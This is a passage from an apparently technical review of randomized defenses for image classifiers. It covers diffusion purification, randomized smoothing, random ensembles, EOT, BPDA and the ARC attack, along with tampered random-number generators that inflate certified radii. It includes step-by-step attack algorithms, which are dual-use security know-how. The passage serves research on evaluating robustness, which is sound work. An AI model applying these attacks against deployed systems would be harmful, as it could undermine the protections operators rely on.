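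Liu and colleagues also found a bug in AutoAttack. Its version for randomized classifiers counted a perturbation as successful after one wrong answer, which could be due to chance. When they tested each candidate 20 times and kept the most harmful one, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%. The bug would matter little in a test with one fixed seed, because an input misclassified once is then misclassified every time. If it affected Lucas and colleagues' experiments, it would have raised the 88% more than the 67%, exaggerating the benefit of fresh noise.

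The two groups may also have fixed different sources of noise. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the starting noise. If the backward noise still varied, their one-seed test resembles the second row of the table above, where the attacker gained only about 2 points. If resetting the seed also repeated the backward noise, their test resembles the last row, and the difference in results would have to come from the weaker attack.

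The lower figures are the better evidence about known draws, because both results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Liu and colleagues used exact gradients and controlled all the noise. The 67% should therefore not be used to claim that DiffPure keeps most of its robustness when attackers know its noise. How much the randomness helps when the draw is secret is less certain, because better attacks on (a) may continue to lower the accuracy measured there.

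Lucas and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. With about five or more copies, the fixed-seed version matched the random one. This is consistent with the findings on purification, because both versions approach the same expected classifier as the number of copies grows, so the particular draw matters less. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between DiffPure, which returns the label from one draw, and a smoothed classifier, which averages over many. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defense that refines a noisy image with an energy-based model (a network that also scores how realistic an input is). It behaved almost identically with fixed and fresh noise, even with a single copy.

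### Why a known seed voids a smoothing certificate

A smoothing certificate proves that the expected classifier, which votes over all possible noise, keeps its label within some radius. A real system estimates that vote from a sample of, for example, 100 noise vectors. The estimate is reliable only if the input does not depend on those vectors.

An attacker who knows the vectors ε₁ to ε₁₀₀ can break this condition by finding a δ for which f(x + δ + εᵢ) returns the same wrong label for at least 51 of them. Such a δ may exist even if f is correct at x + δ under 99% of the noise, because 100 vectors are a tiny part of the noise distribution. The expected classifier is then still right at x + δ, as the certificate guarantees, but the deployed system is wrong every time. The random-sign method for streaming data fails in the same way when a list matches its signs.

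Lucas and colleagues accept that a known fixed seed voids the certificate. In their tests, however, PGD succeeded about as often against unknown noise as against known noise once the system used at least five copies, so revealing the seed may barely change the measured robustness. The operator of a system with a known fixed seed can still report an attack result, as with any deterministic classifier, but not a certified radius. Keeping the seed secret helps only until the attacker can start to infer the noise from the answers, whereas fresh, unpredictable noise for each answer keeps the sample independent of the input.

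### Attacks through the generator

An attacker may also tamper with the generator. Dahiya and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter the software, hardware or cloud service that supplies the random numbers. They cite Dual EC, a generator that had a backdoor from the US National Security Agency and that the company RSA made the default in its cryptography library.

Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the generator that supplies the 64-bit random integers NumPy turns into Gaussian noise. The lowest eight bits of each integer choose a slice of the bell curve, the ninth sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. In one attack, they forced the sign bit so that all the noise was positive. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with randomized smoothing, using 10,000 noise samples for each. The certified radius of one image was 81 times too large. Of the images that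 got the same label with and without tampering, 28% had a radius more than 1.5 times too large.

A milder version, which changed only some of the negative signs, still inflated the radius by more than 1.5 times for 9% of images. The three most sensitive tests did not reliably detect this version until the sequences exceeded 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. With a million bits, only 299 of 1,000 sequences passed the simplest test, compared with at least 980 expected from a sound generator. A different attack moved some of the noise closer to zero, and 5,000 samples of the altered noise also passed a standard test of whether they follow a bell curve.

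These attacks do not require the attacker to predict anything, so a cryptographically strong generator is not a sufficient defense. Dahiya and colleagues note that cryptographers mainly need unpredictable numbers, while machine learning needs numbers with the right distribution. A claim of type (a) or (c) must therefore explicitly include the assumption that attackers can neither predict nor influence the draw. A claim that relies on a smoothing certificate must also explicitly include the assumption that the noise samples are independent and follow the distribution used in the proof. Both assumptions apply to the generator and to the code that turns its random bits into noise.

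### Attackers who can only send queries

Many noise defenses aim only to obstruct black-box attackers. A typical black-box attacker makes a small random change to the image and compares the classifier's scores before and after. If the correct label's lead has shrunk, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries another. Fresh noise in both scores can reverse the result of this comparison, leading the attacker to keep unhelpful changes and discard helpful ones.

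*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each input and shows that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's trial changes. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) instead adds noise to the features, the values inside the network, and derives the probability that the attacker makes the wrong choice. This probability rises with the ratio of the defender's noise variance to the attacker's, and with how strongly the attacker's loss responds to the features compared with the input. It eventually levels off, so adding more noise then brings little further benefit.

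Nguyen and colleagues tested their defense on 1,000 images per data set. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a VGG19 network with Square, which changes square patches of the image. With 10,000 queries per image, Square reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.1%. Adding noise to the input raised this to 27.1%, and adding noise to the features raised it to 58.4%, while accuracy without an attack fell by less than 1.5 points. On ImageNet, feature noise raised a different network's accuracy under the same attack from 0% to 69.1%.

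The benefit shrank when the attacker sent each trial image ten times and averaged the scores. With the same total of 10,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 figures fell from 58.4% to 23.1% for feature noise and from 27.1% to 3.2% for input noise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that noise cannot stop an attacker who averages or uses more queries. It proposes distorting the returned scores deterministically so that averaging does not help, though this also only increases the number of queries the search needs. Attackers do not necessarily need scores. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports breaking several randomized defenses using labels alone.

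None of these results supports a claim about white-box attackers. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the network's average scores unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if the altered input fools the averaged classifier. As they acknowledge, every adversarial input for the original network is then also adversarial for the defended one. Without the noise, Square found such inputs for 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the assumption holds, those inputs also defeat the defense, and a white-box attacker can find them by switching off the noise in a private copy of the model. The 58.4% therefore measures how hard adversarial inputs are to find with 10,000 noisy queries, not how many images are safe.

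For the same reason, the figure does not cover an attacker who prepares inputs on a similar network and then submits them. Nguyen and colleagues leave these transfer attacks to future work.

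## When randomizing lowers the worst-case error

If the draw stays secret, the worst-case expected error (a) is the right measure. By this measure, a defender with several classifiers may get a lower error by picking one at random for each answer than by always using the best one. This depends mainly on whether a single perturbation can fool several of the classifiers at once.

### The payoff table

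This is a two-player zero-sum game. The defender chooses a probability for each classifier, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, chooses a perturbation. The attacker's payoff is the probability of an error, and the defender loses the same amount. The table shows the payoffs for the earlier three-model example, with a fourth perturbation added.

| Attacker submits | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Equal mix |
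|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + δ₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x + δ₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x + δ₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x + δ₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that δ₄ is not available. A defender who always uses the same model has a worst-case error of 1, and an equal mix of the models cuts this to 1/3. The attacker can guarantee an error of 1/3 by picking δ₁, δ₂ or δ₃ at random with equal probability. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

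Once the attacker can use δ₄, which fools all three models, every mix has a worst-case error of 1, so randomizing doesn't help. A perturbation that fools only models 1 and 2 would instead raise the worst-case error of the equal mix to 2/3, but the defender can lower it to 1/2 by using model 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

The defender has to use one mix for all inputs in a data set. If a perturbation like δ₄ exists for 90% of inputs and the other 10% have only perturbations like those in the first three rows, the equal mix has an adversarial risk of 93%, compared with 100% for any one model.

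### Equilibria, and the case without an attacker

Meunier and colleagues prove their result about who announces a strategy first for whole data distributions and infinite families of classifiers, under mild conditions on the loss. It implies that the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender can get as close to the optimum as desired. If the number of classifiers is finite, the defender can also reach the optimum exactly. The attacker doesn't need to randomize against a fixed mix of classifiers, so an evaluator can look for a single best perturbation per input.

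Without an attacker, mixing classifiers can't lower the error below that of the best member, because the mix's ordinary error is the weighted average of its members' errors. Under attack, the mix's worst-case error can be lower than the weighted average of its members' worst-case errors, because the attacker has to use one perturbation against all of them.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made an influential case for mixing. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if both players must be deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better. They also built a randomized classifier that reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of PGD adapted to randomized classifiers, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, which trains one network on attacked images.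 Later work weakened both the theoretical and the experimental argument.

### When a mix beats its members

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when randomizing lowers the worst-case error. It uses the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. For each input, the gap is the total probability, under the defender's mix, of all the classifiers the attacker can fool using a different perturbation for each if needed, minus the largest total probability of classifiers the attacker can fool with a single perturbation. This equals the expected worst-case error (b) minus the worst-case expected error (a) for that input.

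Their main formula is

risk of the mix = weighted average of the members' risks − average matching penny gap.

A mix therefore beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk in the family. Adding a weak model to the mix raises the members' average risk, so it helps only if it widens the gap by more than that. In the three-model example, the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 without δ₄ and 0 with it.

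Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of linear classifiers in which the attacker can fool each one, but only by moving the input in a direction that fools none of the others. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, while a mix spread evenly over all directions has a risk of 0. In contrast, mixing never helps when the classifiers' decision boundaries are parallel, because if the attacker can fool two of them separately, one perturbation fools both.

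### When a deterministic classifier does as well

For problems with two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, given any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier returns label 1. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that returns label 1 whenever h(x) > α. They show that the average risk of these classifiers, over all thresholds, is no higher than the risk of the randomized one, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

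In an example on the line from Meunier and colleagues, half of the data lies at 0 with label −1, and the rest lies at −1 and 1 with label +1. An equal mix of two classifiers returns +1 with probability 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 and never inside it, and has a risk of 3/4. With a threshold below 1/2, the deterministic version returns +1 everywhere outside the interval, and the attacker can fool it on every point, so its risk is 1. With a threshold of 1/2 or more, it ignores its input and always returns −1, so it errs only on the half of the data labeled +1. Its risk is then 1/2, which is lower than the mix's. The two deterministic risks average to 3/4, as the theorem requires.

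The theorem's best threshold isn't necessarily 1/2, so a majority vote may still be less robust than a single random draw. The deterministic classifier also has to compute h(x) by running every model in the mix, while the randomized system runs only one. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the deterministic version is a form of randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold, and computing it exactly would take infinitely many draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another general method for making noise-adding classifiers deterministic while keeping their performance.

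The theorem fails with three or more labels. Suppose three equally likely inputs with three different labels sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.55. The attacker can move any two inputs into a common region, but can't move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier has to favor one of the two labels in each common region, so it can protect at most one input completely, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can return either label with probability 1/2 in each common region, which gives every input an error of 1/2.

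In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study when randomizing lowers the worst-case error for discrete data distributions. They identify three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomization to help, and construct several distributions where it significantly reduces the optimal risk. These results don't establish whether photographs meet the conditions at the usual perturbation limits.

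### How much a mix of networks can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper bounds the gain from the robustness of the individual models. Sort M models by adversarial risk, so that η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, they prove that

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ risk of the mix ≤ η_M.

No tighter bounds are possible if the individual risks are all one knows.

For two models, they also give the optimal mix. Let d be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same perturbation. If d is larger than η₂ − η₁, the best choice is to use each model with probability 1/2, which gives a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − d)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the more robust model.

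Suppose the two models have risks of 0.50 and 0.56. If d is 0.10, it exceeds the 0.06 difference between the risks, so choosing between the models with a fair coin is best and gives a risk of 0.48. If d is only 0.04, the defender should use the first model alone. The lower bound on the mix's risk is 0.56/2 = 0.28, and reaching it requires d to be 0.50. The attacker would then need a different perturbation for each model on every input where the first model is vulnerable. Since perturbations often transfer between networks, real mixes are likely to be far from this bound.

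Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about transfer between different types of defense. On average, only 21.62% of the perturbations made for one defense fooled another. They put a finite list of attacks and defenses into a payoff table, solved the game by linear programming, and reported a 37.3% increase in robustness on CIFAR-10 over the best single defense. This solution is optimal only against the listed attacks. Low transfer is also weak evidence for a large gap, because even if a perturbation made for one model fails on another, a different one may fool both. Rathbun and colleagues therefore included attacks on several defenses at once, but these can also miss such perturbations.

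### Why gradient attacks overestimate the robustness of a mix

Pinot and colleagues tested their mix with adaptive PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the models. With only a few models, the attack can compute this average exactly, without sampling error. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the attack can still fail.

The analysis covers linear classifiers with two labels. In each step, the averaged gradient is a weighted sum of the models' gradients, so the attack behaves like PGD against a single linear classifier that may not be in the mix. For example, suppose the attacker may move an input by a distance of up to 1. Model 1 errs if the input moves at least 0.9 to the right, and model 2 errs if it moves at least 0.9 upward. Either move makes one model err and gives a fair-coin mix an error of 1/2. But the averaged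 gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only about 0.71 in each direction. Neither model errs, so the evaluator records an error of 0.

The attack fails because it maximizes the average loss, while the error depends on how many models give a wrong label. A perturbation can raise the loss of every model without changing any label. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, adding a random starting point and ten restarts to adaptive PGD raised the measured robust accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, because the restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss that fooled fewer models. The models' gradients can also cancel, which stops the attack early. Methods that train models to have dissimilar gradients can therefore raise the measured robust accuracy without making the system more robust.

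### An attack designed for mixes

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), targets the models one at a time and checks the actual error of the mix:

1. Start with no perturbation and order the models from most to least probable.
2. Approximate the current model by a linear one near the current input, and find the shortest route to a wrong label.
3. Add a step in that direction to the perturbation found so far, large enough to fool the approximated model if its boundary is within reach. Rescale the result to the allowed step size, and keep the total perturbation within the overall limit.
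4. Compute the accuracy of the mix on the new input, and keep the change only if the accuracy has not risen.
5. Move on to the next model, and repeat the whole cycle many times.

If all the models are binary linear classifiers that classify the unaltered input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever such a perturbation exists. Adaptive PGD has no such guarantee. For neural networks, ARC is a heuristic, so its results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

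The table shows results for mixes of two networks trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. The perturbation limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Data set and network | One network, PGD | Mix, adaptive PGD | Mix, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
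| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the mix seems to gain more than 10 points over the single network, but the whole gain disappears under ARC. The single-network column uses a different attack, which could distort the comparison. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixing probability, using ARC throughout, and accuracy was always highest when the system used only the first network.

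Simple arithmetic could have shown that 61.10% was too high for the mix's robust accuracy. The single network in the first row is also the first member of the mix, which used it about 90% of the time. PGD had already found perturbations that made this network misclassify 54.34% of the images. The same perturbations make the mix misclassify those images at least 90% of the time, so its robust accuracy can't exceed about 45.66 + 0.1 × 54.34 = 51.1%. Any evaluator can run this check by attacking only the most probable member.

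ARC also shows that transfer tests reveal little about a mix's robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to be vulnerable to different perturbations. Each resisted about 87% of the perturbations made for the others but none of those made for itself. If no perturbation fooled more than one network, an equal mix would have a robust accuracy of 67%. Its measured robust accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC, which means many perturbations must fool more than one network.

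Mixing can still help if every member is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) trained networks one after another, each on perturbations aimed at the whole mix so far, including the new network. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a mix of five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% accuracy under ARC, compared with 41.99% for one network. Five networks trained independently on attacked images reached 45.77%, so most of the gain did not require the new training method. A mix of four larger ResNet-18 networks reached 52.13%. A deterministic ensemble of four, which averages its members' scores and takes four times as much computation per answer, reached 52.15%.

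### A score of 90.8% for a system that attackers can break

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, obtained a much higher score for a mix with little robustness. They put a small denoising network in front of a pretrained classifier and trained only the denoiser, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely changes the image but makes the gradients nearly useless to an attacker. A mix of three such systems scored 90.8% on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The test used gradient attacks from AutoAttack, averaged over random draws, followed by Square, the suite's query-based attack.

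An adaptive attack reduced the 90.8% accuracy measured with AutoAttack to 18.2%. The denoiser's output is almost identical to its input, so the attacker can ignore the denoiser, prepare a perturbation against the classifiers behind it, and submit the perturbed input to the complete system. Boytsov and colleagues present the 90.8% as a failure of AutoAttack and do not claim to have built a robust defense.

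The score depended on poor gradients, which weakened the gradient attacks, and on the random choice of system, which weakened Square, the only attack in the suite that could get around those gradients. Against one system with a denoiser, the gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy, but Square, which needs no gradients, cut it to 41.0%. Against the mix of three, Square barely lowered accuracy further, because the random choice of system disrupts its comparisons between queries, much as added noise does.

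AutoAttack works on some mixes. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a mix of three networks with different architectures, all trained on attacked images and without denoisers. At the strongest training setting, the mix had 64% accuracy under standard PGD and 47% under AutoAttack. Its members averaged 52% when PGD attacked them separately. In theory, a mix can't be less robust than its members are on average, so the 47% must reflect a stronger attack, a stricter scoring rule or chance. A mix can score above its members' average, but such a score should be checked by searching for perturbations that fool several members at once.

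### What the theorems support

All these theorems assume that the attacker chooses a perturbation before the draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited queries, but no knowledge of or influence over the random choice. They measure the long-run error rate over fresh draws, not the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The theorems therefore support a claim about the worst-case expected error of a single answer. To measure that error, an evaluator still has to attack the mix itself, using the deployed system's probabilities.

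Mixing can't help against a known-draw attacker, because the risk is then the weighted average of the members' risks, which is never lower than the best member's. In the two-model example with d = 0.10, the fair coin lowered the risk from 0.50 to 0.48. If the attacker learns the result of the coin toss, the risk rises to 0.53, and the defender would have done better to use the first model every time.

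## Expectation over transformation and the defenses it broke

To estimate a worst-case expected error, an evaluator has to search for a perturbation that harms the classifier on average over its random draws. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which modifies PGD so that each step follows a gradient averaged over several draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used EOT to break several randomized defenses. EOT can also fail to find a harmful perturbation when one exists, and some defenses have looked robust only for that reason.

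### The algorithm

An EOT attack on an input x with label y needs a loss L, a step size α, a number of draws N and a number of steps T. The loss uses the scores the network gives each label, because the predicted label alone has no useful gradient.

1. Start with δ = 0 or a random point in the perturbation set Δ.
2. Sample N draws r₁, …, r_N from the classifier's distribution.
3. For each draw, compute the gradient gᵢ of L(f(x + δ; rᵢ), y) with respect to δ.
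4. Average the N gradients.
5. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of the average.
6. If δ has left Δ, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
7. Discard the draws and return to step 2, until the attack has taken T steps.
8. Score the final x + δ on fresh draws.

With N = 1, the attack is ordinary PGD against a classifier whose random draw changes at every step. It requires N × T gradient computations per image.

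The new draws in step 7 are essential. In their strongest test, Xie and colleagues optimized perturbations against a small, fixed collection of resizing and padding patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that these perturbations overfitted to that collection, so they often failed on the patterns the classifier drew later.

### Exchanging the gradient and the average

The attacker wants the gradient of the average loss but can compute only the gradient for one draw at a time. EOT relies on the identity

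∇ E_r[ L(f(x + δ; r), y) ] = E_r[ ∇ L(f(x + δ; r), y) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ. The average of N sampled gradients is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient the attacker wants.

The identity holds if the distribution of r does not depend on the input, the loss for almost every draw changes without jumps as δ changes, and the average size of the gradients is finite. It can fail for the error e(δ, r), which jumps between 0 and 1. The slope of e(δ, r) is zero wherever it exists, so the average slope is zero, yet the per-draw error, which is the average of e(δ, r), can change smoothly with δ. The attack therefore needs a smooth substitute for the error, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. As the attacks on mixes of models showed, raising the average of this substitute does not always raise the error.

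Stochastic activation pruning violates the first condition because the chance of dropping an activation depends on its size and therefore on the input. The exact gradient then includes a term for how these probabilities change with the input, but averaging the sampled gradients omits it. The attack on this defense worked without that term.

### How many draws

Averaging N gradients divides the variance by N, so the typical error shrinks with the square root of N. This matters most for pixels with a weak average gradient, because step 5 uses only the sign. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is a fifth of the standard deviation across draws, and the noise is bell-shaped. One draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, ten draws 74% and 64 draws 95%.

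In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured how the number of random draws, N, affects the variability of DiffPure's averaged gradient on one CIFAR-10 image. For each N, they computed the averaged gradient 20 times and recorded how far apart the results were. The spread dropped sharply at first and leveled off at around 64 draws. Most earlier attacks on diffusion purification had used 10 to 20 draws.

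Increasing the number of draws N reduces only the random error in the gradient estimate. If the code computes each gradient wrongly, the estimate will still converge to the wrong direction.

### What a failed attack implies

EOT searches for the perturbation that gives the worst-case expected error (a). If it finds one with a per-draw error of 0.6, then (a) is at least 0.6, and so is the expected worst-case error (b), which is never smaller than (a). If the strongest perturbation it finds has a per-draw error of 0.1, (a) could still be 1, because the search may have missed a stronger one. A failed attack puts no upper limit on either error, however many draws it used.

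### The defenses broken in 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference for 2018. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partially, without knowing the outcome of any random draw.

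The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used only attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by division by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% when perturbations were limited to 0.015 of the pixel range (about 4/255) and to 0% when the limit was 0.031 (about 8/255). Even when they counted an attack as successful only if all ten draws gave a wrong label, accuracy at the larger limit was below 10%.

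Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on random resizing and padding had left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network originally classified correctly. EOT reduced this to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the same randomly chosen wrong label on all ten draws. EOT met this standard on every image, so the per-draw errors must have been close to 1, and a majority vote would not have helped this defense.

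A third defense, by Guo and colleagues, used several image transformations, which included cropping and rescaling the image at random, dropping random pixels and filling them in, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under attack, and the designers thought it particularly important that attackers could not see the random choices. EOT alone defeated the cropping.

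The other two transformations have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real transformation in the forward pass but substitutes a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats the transformed image as if it were the input. The combined attack reduced the strongest defense to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation limit its designers considered.

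### Too little randomness to matter

These results seemed to show that ordinary attacks fail on randomized defenses and that attacks must average over draws to succeed. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning the published attacks with N = 1, otherwise changing only the number of steps and the step size. The table gives the number of gradient computations per image and the share of attacks that succeeded.

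| Defense | With EOT | One draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |

Results were similar for two later defenses, against which attacks using one draw per step had success rates of 98.4% and 96.1%. In another test, the classifier rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. An attack using 50 gradient computations succeeded on every image, whether it took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

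Gao and colleagues explain that PGD already averages over draws when it takes many small steps, because each step uses a new draw and the random parts of the steps largely cancel. The original evaluations therefore lacked enough steps on new draws more than they lacked averaging itself. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used one step, and Xie and colleagues reused the same patterns.

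EOT helped against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues tried to force particular wrong labels from a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, PGD without EOT succeeded on 34.8% of images using 1,000 steps with one noise draw each, while PGD with EOT succeeded on 40.3% using 100 steps with ten draws each. With half as much noise, PGD without EOT performed well if it ran for more steps.

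### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A defender could respond by adding more randomness, but a network that was not trained on heavily transformed images will misclassify many of them. Defenders usually fix this by training it on such images, which makes it more invariant, meaning that it tends to give the same label with and without the transformation. If the network were perfectly invariant, the defended classifier would behave just like the undefended one.

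Gao and colleagues show a version of this trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around its label y with a standard deviation of 1, and y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The undefended classifier returns the sign of the input, and the attacker can shift the input by up to ε. The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which blurs and shifts the data. Retraining corrects the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the blur. They prove that robustness strictly decreases as the defender restores invariance in this way.

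They measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. The table uses their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1 and adds the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
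| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, with a vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows the trade-off, with robustness rising when the noise is added and falling again as the defender restores invariance. It rises because the noise makes the classifier lose its less secure correct answers even without an attack, and those that remain are harder to overturn. In the last column, the noise never helps. Reporting only the third column would present the lost accuracy as a gain in robustness.

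The theorem covers a narrow case in which the most harmful perturbation is the same for every draw, because the attacker always pushes the input toward the other class. The worst-case expected error therefore equals the expected worst-case error, so randomizing cannot help in the way it can when draws have different weaknesses.

Experiments on real images agree with the theorem. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations from a defense called BaRT to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. Training on the transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. A classifier that adds Gaussian noise weakened in the same way, but kept more of its robustness.

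### Random transformations and noisy gradients

BaRT, short for Barrage of Random Transforms, was meant to make randomness an effective defense. It applies many kinds of transformation, such as blurring, cropping, color changes and compression, in random order and with random settings. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers attacked BaRT using BPDA, with small networks trained to imitate the transformations.

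Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT on the same ten ImageNet classes and allowed changes of up to 16/255. All their attacks used EOT and differed only in how they obtained the gradient. Accuracy was 52.3% under BPDA with imitation networks and 36.5% under BPDA with the identity function, a much cruder substitute. It was 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients where they existed and BPDA for the rest.

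The imitation networks did badly partly because each of their output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. They could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. They tuned the settings automatically to maximize robust accuracy. The classifier averages its scores over several draws.

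| Attack | ImageNet subset, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On the ImageNet subset, EOT with exact gradients missed nearly all of the defense's vulnerability. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to high variance in the gradients. For a smooth, convex loss, the error of a noisy gradient search after T steps is on the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ bounds the noise in the gradient. Once the second term dominates, halving the noise reduces the error about as much as quadrupling the number of steps. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide, but the attacks that lowered accuracy the most also had the least variable gradients.

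Their attack changes standard EOT in three ways:

- It averages the network's raw scores over the draws first and computes one loss from the averages, whereas EOT averages a separate loss for each draw. The loss is the highest average score of any wrong label minus that of the correct label.
- It gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that pass through the network's more complicated internal paths. Other researchers had found that this makes perturbations transfer better between networks.
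- It replaces the plain gradient step with one that combines several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory.

No single change was enough. Running averages alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it to 51%. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off.

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defense on perturbations made with a 50-step version of their attack. This raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.3%, but two deterministic networks trained on attacked images reached 45.3% and 46.9%. On the ImageNet subset, the defense reached 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for the better of the deterministic networks. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that 50 steps produced perturbations too weak to train on.

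### Gradients through a diffusion model

Diffusion purification makes gradients both noisy and hard to compute. With the usual settings on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reverse diffusion process takes 100 steps, and storing the network's activations for all of them requires more memory than a GPU has.

Nie and colleagues compute the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats the backward run as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction. The solver regenerates the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. But because the solver works in finite steps, the regenerated images can drift from those the defense produced, which makes the gradient inexact.

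Checkpointing gives the exact gradient by doing more computation:

1. Run the purifier forward and save only the image after each step.
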